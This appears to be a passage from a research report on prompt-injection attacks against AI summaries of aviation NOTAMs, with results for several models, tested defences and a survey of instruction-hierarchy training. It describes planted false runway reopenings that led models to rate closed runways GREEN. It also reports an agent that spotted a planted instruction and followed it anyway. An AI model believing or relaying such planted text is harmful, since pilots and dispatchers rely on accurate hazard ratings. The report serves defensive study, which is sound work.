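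The restriction to real runways matters because, according to the FAA's runway data, the generator named a runway that does not exist at its airport in 37 per cent of the English prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra often detected the error and did not rely on the notice. The judges treated the prompt's facts as true and marked the model down for its caution. One judge graded 79 per cent of the model's clean outputs on these scenarios as compromised. For the open models, removing the faulty prompts lowers the lift from 40.3 to 35.9 points, so the main finding still holds.

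### Real notices and plausible claims

Brooker corrected both weaknesses in Phase 2. Brooker drew on an archive of 1,398 active FAA notices from 383 aerodromes and showed them to the models in the full international format, with their original Q lines and Item E text. In the genuine notices, Brooker changed only the validity period, to match the date stated in the prompt.

The core of the test was a set of 40 notices. Sixteen announced a runway closure and required a rating of RED. The other 24 required at least YELLOW. They covered closed taxiways, landing or lighting aids out of service, and work in progress or closed aprons. Each prompt contained one of these notices and four from other airports. The model returned a rating, lists of restrictions and anomalies, and a summary.

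Brooker wrote 24 new planted texts in the terse, all-capitals style of a real notice, with no invented codes and no ready-made answers. Each contradicted the Q line, for example by announcing an early reopening, exempting certain operators or reducing the restriction to advice. The texts were false claims rather than orders, so an attack worked only if the model believed them, in the sense used earlier. They came in two sets of 12, and Brooker used each set on all 40 notices, for a total of 80 attacks per model.

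Code compared each rating with the level that the Q line required. To measure relay, Brooker used two language models from different companies as judges and counted only the outputs that both marked. The table shows the results for the models without added defence.

| Model | Understated, clean (of 40) | Understated, attacked (of 80) | Relay, clean (of 60) | Relay, attacked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
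| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 18 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1 | 27 | 0 | 32 |
| qwen3.8-27b (open) | 0 | 29 | 0 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 6 | 31 | 0 | 26 |

The 60 clean notices in the relay column are the 40 core notices plus 20 others with complicated but genuine remarks on subjects such as cranes, braking action or prior permission. Neither judge marked relay on any of them.

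Every model did worse under attack. gpt-oss-20b gave understated verdicts most often, but it also did so on 6 of 40 clean notices, so planted text raised its rate by about 24 percentage points, compared with 36 for qwen3.8-27b. The relay figures may be too low, because one judge found relay much more often than the other. For GPT-6 Luna, that judge marked 56 of the 80 outputs as relay, while the other marked 32.

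For the strongest models, the counts are small enough that chance needs a closer look. Each attacked notice has a clean twin, so Brooker's test considers only the pairs in which one rating was adequate and the other too low. If planted text had no effect, those pairs would split evenly, like tosses of a coin. On the first set of texts, GPT-6.2 Astra had three such pairs, and in all three the attacked rating was the one that was too low. The probability of a split that one-sided, in either direction, is

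2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

On the second set, Claude Opus 5.5 had six pairs, all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. With fewer than six pairs, the test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Six of the seven models reached that threshold on at least one set, but GPT-6.2 Astra did not. Astra's result alone does not establish an effect on its ratings, but it also relayed planted text in 10 outputs. Brooker did not correct for running many tests, which makes a false positive more likely but would not explain why all seven models moved in the same direction.

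Brooker also put the 12 crude texts from Phase 1 into the real notices. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra understated nothing and relayed nothing, so the new texts must have overcome their resistance, not the move to real notices. The new texts differ from the old ones in both style and content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sounding like a NOTAM from the effect of making a simple, believable claim.

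A few wordings produced most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 relayed only 4 of the 24 texts, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 relayed 7 each, though an attacker can choose a wording that works.

False claims don't always succeed, however. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Thornton on planted comments with the false claim that a piece of software had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that review code, possibly because a code reviewer can examine the software itself, whereas a briefing tool can't inspect the runway.

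### A closed runway rated GREEN

One of the real notices closed runway 09L/27R at Atlanta, and its Q line carried the code for a closed runway. Brooker added a short amendment to Item E saying that airfield staff had cancelled the closure and the runway was back in normal use.

Claude Opus 5.5 rated the airport GREEN and listed no restrictions. However, it listed the amendment as an anomaly, calling it nonstandard and contradictory because a genuine cancellation comes in a separate notice. Its summary reported the runway as available but advised confirming this with air traffic control or the airport before relying on it. The summary added that the rating would be RED if the closure were still in effect.

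Someone who read the whole output carefully would probably have made the call and found the runway closed, but a hurried reader, or a program that takes only the rating, would have received just the GREEN rating. Brooker counts the output as an understated verdict because the rating is below what the code requires.

Breitinger and colleagues would probably have scored the Atlanta result differently. They study text planted on seized computers that investigators search with a language model. They count an error as a successful attack unless the model gives a warning specific enough to point the investigator to the error. The Atlanta warning named the runway, the reason for doubt and the people to ask, so the attack failed under this rule.

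GPT-6.2 Astra gave a worse answer to a similar amendment at St. Louis. It rated the airport GREEN and wrote in its summary that the runway was open for normal operations, without advising a check. It noted in its list of anomalies that the closure code was still there, but treated the amendment as conclusive. The attack would probably count as successful under either rule.

Warnings are less useful when readers see them too often. Without an added defence, Claude Opus 5.5 listed at least one anomaly in each of the 60 clean notices, mostly remarks about the data, such as incomplete coordinates. A dispatcher who saw such a list every day might well stop reading it. Breitinger and colleagues chose their rule knowing that people check automated results less closely than their own work, but they ran no trials with investigators.

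The researchers found a clearer case of a model that recognised a problem and went ahead. In a single run, they planted a note on a disk that told an AI agent to contact a web address before reporting its findings. The agent, built on a small open model, mentioned a possible attack in its written reasoning but contacted the address anyway. A developer who asks a model to look out for suspicious text therefore also has to decide what the model should do when it finds some.

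Missing a runway closure can lead to an accident even when no AI is involved. Flight Safety Australia's *NOTAMs* describes a pilot at Gunnedah who had not read the notices and taxied out on a closed runway. The aircraft hit an excavation hole, and its left main landing gear collapsed. At Temora, another pilot knew of a closure, changed plans in flight and landed on the closed runway with workers and equipment nearby.

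Pilots can already get AI versions of notices. The OzRunways app offers AI translation, according to the same article, and the flight-planning app ForeFlight added plain-language summaries in July 2026 (Ryan, *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, 2026). ForeFlight keeps the original notices available, so pilots can check the summaries against them. Brooker did not test either product.

### Limits of the experiment

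The study's only author, Alex Brooker, founded Airside Labs, which builds tests of AI for aviation, and so has a professional interest in the problem. Brooker wrote both the Phase 2 attacks and the defences. The scripts and outputs are available on request, and Brooker plans to release them publicly.

Brooker ran each Phase 2 prompt once on each model. A model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs, so several of the smaller counts could change on a repeat. Brooker also used each planted text three or four times, so the 80 outputs are not independent and the evidence rests on 24 wordings. Even if all 80 were independent, 5 relays would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent.

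No human has labelled any Phase 2 outputs. The two pilots saw only Phase 1 outputs from open models, so nobody knows how they would have judged the Atlanta answer. The lack of human labels matters more for relay than for the understated verdicts. Ordinary code counted the understated verdicts, but language models judged relay, and sometimes the judge came from the same company as the model it was grading.

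The Q line is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. Brooker chose notices with unambiguous codes, but many notices have ambiguous ones. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, collects their complaints about notices each year. Its *Airline Feedback on NOTAMs* (2025) reports that issuers regularly use a generic code where a precise one exists. In one example, a notice reports an unusable instrument landing system, but its code doesn't indicate this. Genuine free text can also contain real exceptions, such as one for emergency aircraft with prior permission. The other fields can be wrong too. *Errors in NOTAM times*, a concern reported to Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes a runway closure notice that gave local time instead of universal time.

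An understated verdict therefore means that a model departed from the code, and usually, but not always, that it was wrong about the runway. Notices with vague codes would give a model less evidence against a planted claim, so the failure rates might be higher than those in the table.

Real tools could do better than the isolated models in these tests, because a dispatcher, a crew or other software might catch an error. They could also do worse, because Brooker did not test an attacker who revises a text after seeing it fail.

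The system prompt in these runs contained standard briefing instructions and definitions of GREEN, YELLOW and RED, but no rule about which field takes precedence when Item E and the Q line disagree. When Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the Atlanta amendment, it went against aviation conventions but did not break any operator instruction on that point. The undefended results show planted text distorting a task, but they don't test whether it can override a stated rule. Brooker tested that separately by adding such a rule and running the same notices again.

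## Three defences tested on the same notices

Brooker ran the same notices, attacked and clean, under two more conditions. In the first, the system prompt contained a rule about which field to believe when Item E and the Q line disagree. In the second, called the Q code cross check, ordinary code also examined each notice before the model read it. The cross check combined two defences, a severity floor calculated from the Q line and a pattern screen on Item E. The floor worked well, but the screen did some harm.

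### The written rule

The rule draws on Annex 15, ICAO's standard for aeronautical information. It treats Item E as untrusted, so that nothing there can lift a restriction coded in the notice's Q line. The model must not pass on any text that contradicts the codes or does not belong in a NOTAM, and must list it under anomalies instead. It should leave alone ordinary remarks such as reports of braking action, wildlife or a need for prior permission.

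The instruction about conflicts may have mattered more than the statement about Item E. Without the rule, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the planted reopening at Atlanta as irregular but still rated the airport GREEN. With the rule, it rated the same notice RED, listed the runway as closed, reported the planted sentence as an unverified claim and advised planning without the runway. The model could apparently already recognise a breach of the convention, but needed the operator's instruction on how to handle it.

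GPT-6.2 Astra also changed its St. Louis rating from GREEN to RED. The genuine text closed the runway except to aircraft crossing it, and Astra reported it as closed to take-offs and landings. The rule therefore did not make the model discard a real exception, though this is only one example.

### Results on attacks written after the defences

A designer can easily build a defence that works against attacks they have already seen. Brooker therefore finalised both defences before writing the second set of 12 planted texts, the held-out set, and did not change them afterwards. The precaution mattered most for the pattern screen, which matched all 40 attacked notices in the initial set and none in the held-out set.

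The table gives the held-out results, as understated verdicts / relayed outputs, each out of 40.

| Model | No defence | Written rule | Cross check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| qwen3.8-27b (open) | 12 / 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 5 |
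| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 14 / 16 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 3 |

Without a defence, the five commercial models produced 34 understated verdicts and 35 relays in 200 outputs. With the written rule, they produced neither. The initial set gave the same result, and so did the crude texts from Phase 1, apart from one relay by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The open models improved, but qwen3.8-27b still understated 2 of 40 verdicts and gpt-oss-20b understated 7 of 40. These are the study's direct cases of planted text overriding a safety rule, because the system prompt had a rule for exactly this situation and the models' answers went against it.

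Several of the seven may be ordinary mistakes, because gpt-oss-20b had also understated 6 of 40 clean notices, which contained no attack. Its results on the initial set, where it understated 14 verdicts with the rule and 17 without it, are harder to explain that way. qwen3.8-27b had understated no clean notices, and neither model had relayed anything from one, so the planted text is the likely cause of qwen3.8-27b's understated verdicts and of any relaying by either model.

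### A floor that code enforces

In the cross check, code works out the lowest acceptable rating from the Q line and states it in the prompt. The cross-check column above shows what the models did with that information. gpt-oss-20b still went below the stated minimum in 2 held-out cases and 3 initial ones. Code can prevent this by applying the floor again after the model has answered:

```
Ratings in order: GREEN < YELLOW < RED

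1. Read the Q code from the notice.              QMRLC
2. Split it into a subject and a condition.      MR = runway, LC = closed
3. Look up the minimum rating for that pair.     RED
4. If the model's rating is lower, raise it to the minimum.
```

In one line:

final rating = max(model's rating, floor(Q code))

For the undefended Atlanta answer, this gives max(GREEN, RED) = RED. Brooker defines an understated verdict as a rating below the floor, and the final rating can never be below the floor, so no understated verdicts can remain, whatever the model wrote. The lookup reads only the five-letter code, which the attacker in this study cannot change, so no wording in Item E can affect it.

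The guarantee is partly true by definition. The same table of minimum ratings sets the floor and scores the test, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the table is right. Somebody has to write that table, since the FAA's *Appendix B. International NOTAM (Q) Codes* gives the meaning of each pair of letters but no severity.

A closed runway is easy to enter in the lookup table, but other conditions are harder. The condition LL means that a runway is usable for a certain length and width. Those figures are in Item E, so a runway that has lost fifty metres has the same code as one that has lost half its length. The condition XX means that no code fits and that plain language follows, so the lookup finds no severity and there is no coded condition for the written rule to cover. Both defences therefore give the least protection to the notices with generic codes that IATA complains about. IATA's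 examples also include four different codes for wildlife hazards, so even a careful table could give similar hazards different severity floors.

The code can also be too severe. One notice that IATA lists as too trivial to publish has the code QLRAS, which according to the FAA's tables means all the landing area lighting is unserviceable, but its Item E reports one failed light at a taxiway holding point. A model could read Item E and rate the notice sensibly, but an enforced floor would raise the rating again.

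Excessive caution isn't always safe. IFALPA's *NOTAM Reporting Guidance* (2025), a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations, describes a Boeing 747 freighter that overran a runway at Halifax in 2018 and was destroyed. Cluttered notices had led the crew to believe the longer runway had no approaches or lighting available, which influenced their decision to land on the shorter one. Brooker counted ratings that were too low but not those that were too high, so the harm from ratings that are too high is unknown.

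The floor changes only the rating, so it does not stop a model from relaying planted text. Applied to the undefended Atlanta answer, it would have put a RED rating above a summary that described the runway as available. With the cross check, qwen3.8-27b still relayed planted text in 5 held-out outputs and gpt-oss-20b in 3. Code could print the coded condition beside the summary as a correction, but the correction would be incomplete because QMRLC means only that a runway is closed, and the runway's number appears only in Item E.

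A forged notice whose code and text agree would also pass. If both report that the runway is open, the lookup finds nothing severe and does not change the model's rating. A forged cancellation would be worse, because it would remove the genuine closure from the list of active notices, along with the floor that the closure sets on the rating. The written rule would not catch either forgery, because neither contains a contradiction.

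### When the screen found nothing

The pattern screen compared Item E with a fixed list of wordings about reopenings, exemptions and overrides, and the code put the result in the prompt. The table shows how often each model then listed at least one anomaly, which Brooker counts as a flag. The first two columns cover the 40 held-out attacks, and the other three cover the 60 clean notices.

| Model | Attacks, rule | Attacks, cross check | Clean, no defence | Clean, rule | Clean, cross check |
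|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 35 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39 | 37 | 60 | 34 | 23 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 38 | 38 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37 | 31 | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| qwen3.8-27b (open) | 23 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 18 | 13 | 22 | 5 (of 59) | 5 |

The screen helped when it matched. On the initial set, six models flagged all 40 attacks, and gpt-oss-20b flagged 34, compared with 18 when it had only the rule.

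The code missed every attack in the held-out set, and the models then received a prompt stating that it had detected no conflict. Six of the seven models flagged fewer attacks than they had with the rule alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra flagged the same number. Together, the seven models flagged 201 of 280 attacks, down from 231. They missed 37 that they had flagged before and flagged 7 that they had missed. qwen3.8-27b had the largest drop, from 23 flags to 11.

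Brooker attributes the result to the models reading the message as clearance. This seems likely, since the message came from the operator's own software and contradicted any suspicion the notice might have raised. The experiment doesn't quite prove it, because the cross check introduced the floor and the screen's message together. A run with the same floor and a screen that added no message would separate their effects. Brooker recommends that a screen report what it finds and otherwise add nothing to the prompt, which is easy enough to adopt without waiting for that run.

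Losing the flags had little effect on the ratings because the stated floor supported them. But a RED rating on a closed runway looks the same whether or not somebody has tampered with the notice, so without a flag the operator may never learn that planted text is getting into the feed. The number of useful warnings may also be lower than the count in the table, since Brooker did not check whether each flag referred to the planted text.

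False statements are hard to screen for, although a better screen would miss fewer attacks. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested a defence that detects suspected injections and removes them before an AI agent acts. They varied how the planted text argued for the same harmful result. The defence reduced the success rate of attacks that stated the attacker's goal outright to 2.4 per cent, but 12.1 per cent of attacks that made a false claim about the current state of affairs still succeeded. A planted report that a runway has reopened is a false claim of this kind.

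### False alarms on clean notices

With the written rule, every model flagged fewer clean notices, probably because the rule's last part lists the remarks to leave alone. Claude Opus 5.5 went from flagging all 60 clean notices to flagging none, and it still flagged 38 of the 40 held-out attacks.

Two commercial models still raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Luna flagged 11 clean notices (18 per cent) and Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 34 (57 per cent). Both were more likely to flag the 20 notices with complicated but genuine remarks, of which Luna flagged 10 and Haiku 19. Most of these flags concerned real oddities in the data, such as generic Q codes, but they are false alarms for anyone looking for an attack. Haiku resisted the held-out attacks as well as Opus did, so an operator can't infer a model's false-alarm rate from its resistance.

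According to EUROCONTROL's *NOTAM prioritization with AI*, staff at the operations centre that balances air traffic across Europe monitor 600 to 800 notices a day by hand, and only about 1.5 per cent require an immediate update to the centre's systems. On a day with 700 notices, that is 10 or 11. At the rates in the table, GPT-6.2 Astra would flag about 23 clean notices that day, GPT-6 Luna about 128 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 397.

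If one of the 700 notices contained planted text and the model flagged it, roughly one in 25 of Astra's flags would concern the attack. With Haiku it would be one in 400, and a dispatcher who had opened the first hundred and found nothing would probably not read the rest carefully. These figures are only a guide, because a third of the study's clean notices were chosen for their complexity and an ordinary day's notices may be simpler. Three models flagged none of the 60 notices, but this does not prove that their rate is zero, and even a rate of 1 per cent would produce seven flags a day.

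Pilots have less time than dispatchers and already receive more notices than they can comfortably read. The crew at Halifax had 98 notices. IFALPA also describes the Air Canada flight that nearly landed on an occupied taxiway at San Francisco in 2017, after its pilots missed a runway closure notice in the middle of a 27-page briefing. A tool that attached a warning to half the notices would lengthen such a briefing and make the important warning harder to find.

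Extra notes can mislead as well as distract. In 2022, a captain at Brisbane misread a dispatcher's note, dismissed a relevant notice and took off from a closed section of runway.

### How far to trust the written rule

In Phase 1, Brooker had tried two simpler defences on four open models, with weaker results. One was a preamble with weaker wording, which marked the text of the notices as untrusted data. In one run it cut the share of compromised outputs by 84 per cent, from 58.0 to 9.1 per cent, but on a freshly generated set of prompts it cut the share by only 48 per cent, from 37.7 to 19.6 per cent. The other was a keyword filter on the input, which cut the share on that second set from 37.7 to 21.8 per cent. Neither test measured the effect on clean notices.

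The Phase 1 notices had no Q line, so the preamble could only identify what a model should distrust, not what it should rely on instead. The Phase 2 rule named the field that should take precedence. This may be why it worked so much better, although the models and the planted texts also changed between the phases.

Other experiments confirm that the effect of a written defence varies by model. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, planted false conclusions in financial, legal and general documents, using the professional language of each field. Placing markers around the document to label it as untrusted reduced the rate of successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 14.4 to 6.7 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B the rate was 22.2 per cent without the markers and 23.3 per cent with them.

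Pai found that rewriting each document in neutral language before the model read it reduced the attacks' success rate to between 3 and 10 per cent on all three models tested. Pai's explanation is that rewriting removes the authoritative tone but keeps the facts. If so, it would probably help less with a NOTAM, where the planted text is a short factual claim that a faithful rewrite would keep.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents with command-line access explicit instructions against injection. On tasks chosen because the agents were vulnerable to attack, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Two ready-made classifiers for unsafe text left the rate at about 44 per cent. The instructions also raised one model's completion rate on its assigned tasks by 42 percentage points and lowered another's by 17. Most of the planted text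 in the study consisted of orders, so agents following the instructions had an easier distinction to make than agents following a NOTAM rule.

The closest comparison to the NOTAM rule is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues define an injection as an attempt to influence a decision that the source of the text has no right to make. In each of their 90 cases, the user's request settled the targeted decision or named the record that did. In one case, the user told the agent to base a refund on the platform's order record, which allowed $899.99, while the buyer's evidence claimed $1,074.99. Without any further defence, 17.0 per cent of attacks succeeded across five models. Naming the right source was therefore not enough by itself, although these models were older than the commercial ones in the NOTAM study and the requests included no instructions for handling contradictory text.

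Against that background, the commercial models' results under Brooker's rule are impressive. Understated verdicts fell from 34 to none and relays from 35 to none. These drops are too large to put down to chance, and the operator only had to add one rule to a prompt. Results on the held-out set also show that the rule did not depend on familiar phrases.

The test was narrower for the rule than for the screen, however. The new texts used different words, but they all contradicted an intact Q line, which is the situation the rule describes. Brooker checked that they avoided the screen's patterns but made no comparable effort to defeat the rule, and nobody revised a text after seeing it fail.

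An operator who uses one of these commercial models therefore has good reason to add the rule, and can expect it to stop most false claims from someone who has not practised against it. The operator also has strong reason to enforce the floor, because nothing written in Item E can lower it, even if an attacker who practises finds wording that gets past the rule.

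## How well models rank conflicting instructions

A written rule such as Brooker's works only if the model follows it when other text contradicts it. Developers have been training models to do this since 2024. The best models now give the right instruction priority in nearly every case on one large test, but others fail most of the time when the conflicting text comes from a tool. The tests consist mostly of commands and include few false statements of fact.

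### The instruction hierarchy as a training target

The idea of ranking instructions by privilege comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Real operating systems give most programs fewer rights, and the paper proposed that a model should likewise defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. They ranked the system message first, the user second and tool outputs last, and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts.

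OpenAI later added a level between system and user for the developer of an application. Its researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that starts from every possible answer and works down the levels:

```
B(0) = all possible answers
B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i)    if some answer belongs to both
B(i) = B(i−1)           otherwise
```

C(i) is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, and B(i) is the set still allowed after applying that level. Suppose the operator's rule is to report every closed runway, the dispatcher wants a one-sentence answer, and a notice contains a planted order to leave a closure out. Some one-sentence answers report every closure, so the model should follow the dispatcher's instruction too. No answer can both report every closure and omit one, so the model should ignore the planted order.

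The result depends on how the operator words its rule. If the rule said only that the tool must never describe a closed runway as usable, an answer that omitted the closure would not break it. The procedure would then let the planted order stand, unless the dispatcher's question ruled it out. Operators should therefore specify what a briefing must include as well as what it must not. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a tool's output supplies information for the task and has no authority to issue new instructions, even ones that don't interfere with the task.

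### Marking sources and training on conflicts

One group of methods changes what the model receives. In the standard design, a token starts with the same vector wherever it appears. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second vector that depends on the source:

starting vector = vector for the token + vector for its source level

Each piece of text has one of four source levels, depending on who supplied it. During training, the model learns a vector for each level, which is added to the starting vectors of the tokens at that level. The word CLOSED therefore has a different starting vector in the operator's rule than in Item E, and an attacker who can only add words to Item E cannot change their source level. This should reduce the role confusion described earlier, but the design doesn't guarantee its removal, because all the vectors still go through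 one calculation and the model has to learn how much weight to give the source level. ASIDE, a later design, rotates the starting vectors of data tokens instead of adding anything to them.

StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions it finds in data. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, in which each training example has one input and two answers, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The researcher who led both projects has since applied the same technique to an unusual but instructive set of examples.

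In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) split every task into goals, which set what the model should do, and constraints, which limit how it does it. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. They built 9,544 examples of conflicts between goals. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the case of every letter in the system message. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside XML tags. A short program can compute both the right and wrong answers, so nobody has to judge which is which.

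These examples look nothing like ordinary use, but they teach the model to treat the higher-ranked message as an operation and the lower-ranked one as material for it. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on four existing tests with quite different conflicts:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict ÷ score without one

The average rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B, two small open models. In one case, a software repository's documentation included a request to install a program. The original Qwen model tried to run the installer, whereas the trained model summarised the repository and checked with the user first. Average performance on tasks without conflicts hardly changed (up 1.7 points for Qwen and down 1.1 for Gemma). When Chen and colleagues combined their examples with older ones, some scores passed 100 per cent, meaning the model did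 better with a conflict than without one. They regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and suggest adding examples without conflicts.

### Reinforcement learning and a logic solver

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* to teach models to reason, before answering, about how the user's message relates to the system prompt. They made their training set by rewriting existing tasks so that some of the user's requests conflicted with the system prompt. Guo and colleagues object that the conflicting messages in this set are fixed and rather mild, that some of the tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to which instruction takes priority, and that training on the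 set tends to make a model refuse too much.

The training tasks are deliberately easy. The system message might require a certain word in every answer or forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks the result. A second model writes the conflicting message and revises it in response to the answers of the model being trained, so the conflicts become harder as that model improves. Some tasks include a request that only looks forbidden. For example, the system message may contain a password and state that it is not confidential, so refusing to repeat it counts as a failure.

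Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average robustness score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The model's score rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal set of planted instructions, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. It kept its scores in science and mathematics but became slightly worse at conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

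When the training left out tasks that only look forbidden, the model's robustness score was slightly higher (95.7 per cent against 94.1), but its helpfulness on safety-related requests was 61 per cent instead of 77. Someone who compared the two versions on robustness alone would have picked the one that refused too much, and dispatchers would soon stop using a briefing tool with that fault.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, hand the decision to a logic solver, a program that finds the best combination of items under fixed rules. Software first divides all the text into single instructions and labels each with its level. A language model then looks for pairs that contradict each other. The solver may not select both members of such a pair, and it gives each instruction a weight:

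w = B^(K − A)

Each instruction has a weight of B^(K−A), where A is its level (0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for tools and documents), K is the depth of the hierarchy and B is a large number. With K at 2 and B at 10, a system instruction weighs 100, a user instruction 10 and a notice 1. The solver selects the set of non-conflicting instructions with the greatest total weight. It drops a planted order that contradicts the system prompt but keeps any lower-ranked text that conflicts with nothing. B has to be large enough that lower-ranked instructions together cannot outweigh one at a higher level.

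The solver's choice is exact, but it depends on the language model detecting the contradiction, and running the solver adds delay. Yang and colleagues therefore used the solver's decisions to label 43,380 training examples and trained two small models to make the same choices without it. With preference training, Qwen3-4B's score for identifying a language despite a conflicting instruction rose from 4.5 to 70.7. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 0.6 to 15.2 with the same training, and its score on cases where the extra text agreed with the task fell from 95.4 to 47.9. Qwen also became slightly worse at resisting users who tried to take over the system prompt.

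Ranking these methods by their gains would be misleading because the researchers started from different models and used different tests, and a weak model has more room to improve. Most of them also worked with models far smaller than the commercial ones in the NOTAM study. An airline that buys access to a commercial model usually can't retrain it in these ways, so for most operators the important evidence is how well the finished models perform.

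### A test of 32 models

In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer, an AI security company with a commercial interest in the subject, released a benchmark of 2,688 scenarios. In 499, a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. In another 1,824, the user has a legitimate task and the conflicting instruction arrives in an email, web page, file or other tool output. The remaining 365 are controls without a conflict. They ran every scenario five times on each of 32 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings.

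Each run passes or fails. A run passes on the user track if the model follows the system prompt's rule, and on the tool track if the model does not follow the instruction in the tool's output. A refusal can pass if the rule only forbids something, but not if the scenario requires a particular action or content. An empty answer always fails. Code checks the answers where possible, and a language model also judges them in 1,103 scenarios. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on all 300 sampled answers.

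The scenarios fall into 48 families, such as forbidding one word or restricting one tool, and the families fall into seven categories. The researchers average within each family, then across families and categories, so that a family with many scenarios doesn't dominate. They also checked whether models had passed by doing nothing. In a sample of 10,000 passes from the tool track, the model fully completed the user's task 79 per cent of the time and substantially completed it another 17 per cent. In the other 4 per cent or so, the model resisted the planted instruction but did no useful work.

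The table gives a selection of the results, in per cent.

| Model | User contradicts system prompt | Tool output contradicts user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open, with reasoning) | 95.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
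| Grok 4.20 (with reasoning) | 92.7 | 61.2 | 76.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B (open) | 60.4 | 5.4 | 32.9 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 77.1 |

The models averaged 96.6 per cent on the user-track controls and 98.3 per cent on the tool-track controls, so the failures come mainly from the conflicts rather than an inability to do the tasks.

The lower average on the tool track matters more for a briefing tool, because notices arrive as tool output or documents. An operator should not infer a model's score on one track from its score on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, kept to the system prompt's rules when users tried to override them in 92.7 per cent of cases, but resisted instructions in tool output in only 61.2 per cent. Newer versions do not always do better either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3 points lower on the tool track than the two Opus models before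 it, although it did better on the user track.

A score of 100 per cent on 1,824 scenarios, repeated five times, is impressive, but the researchers generated the scenarios from 28 template families and fixed them in advance. The result is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who keeps revising a text until it works.

### What stricter wording achieved

The benchmark also varies the firmness of the system prompt's wording across three levels. On the user track, the first level gives only the rule, the second adds instructions to ignore attempts to override it, and the third also prescribes the exact refusal the model should give. On the tool track, the first level has no warning about tool output, the second briefly states that such output is untrusted, and the third warns in detail about prompt injection.

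| Per cent passed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User track, mean of 32 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |
| User track, DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
| Tool track, mean of 32 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 76.2 |
| Tool track, Grok 4.20 (with reasoning) | 31.0 | 63.7 | 88.9 |
| Tool track, Nova 2 Lite | 31.6 | 31.1 | 35.2 |

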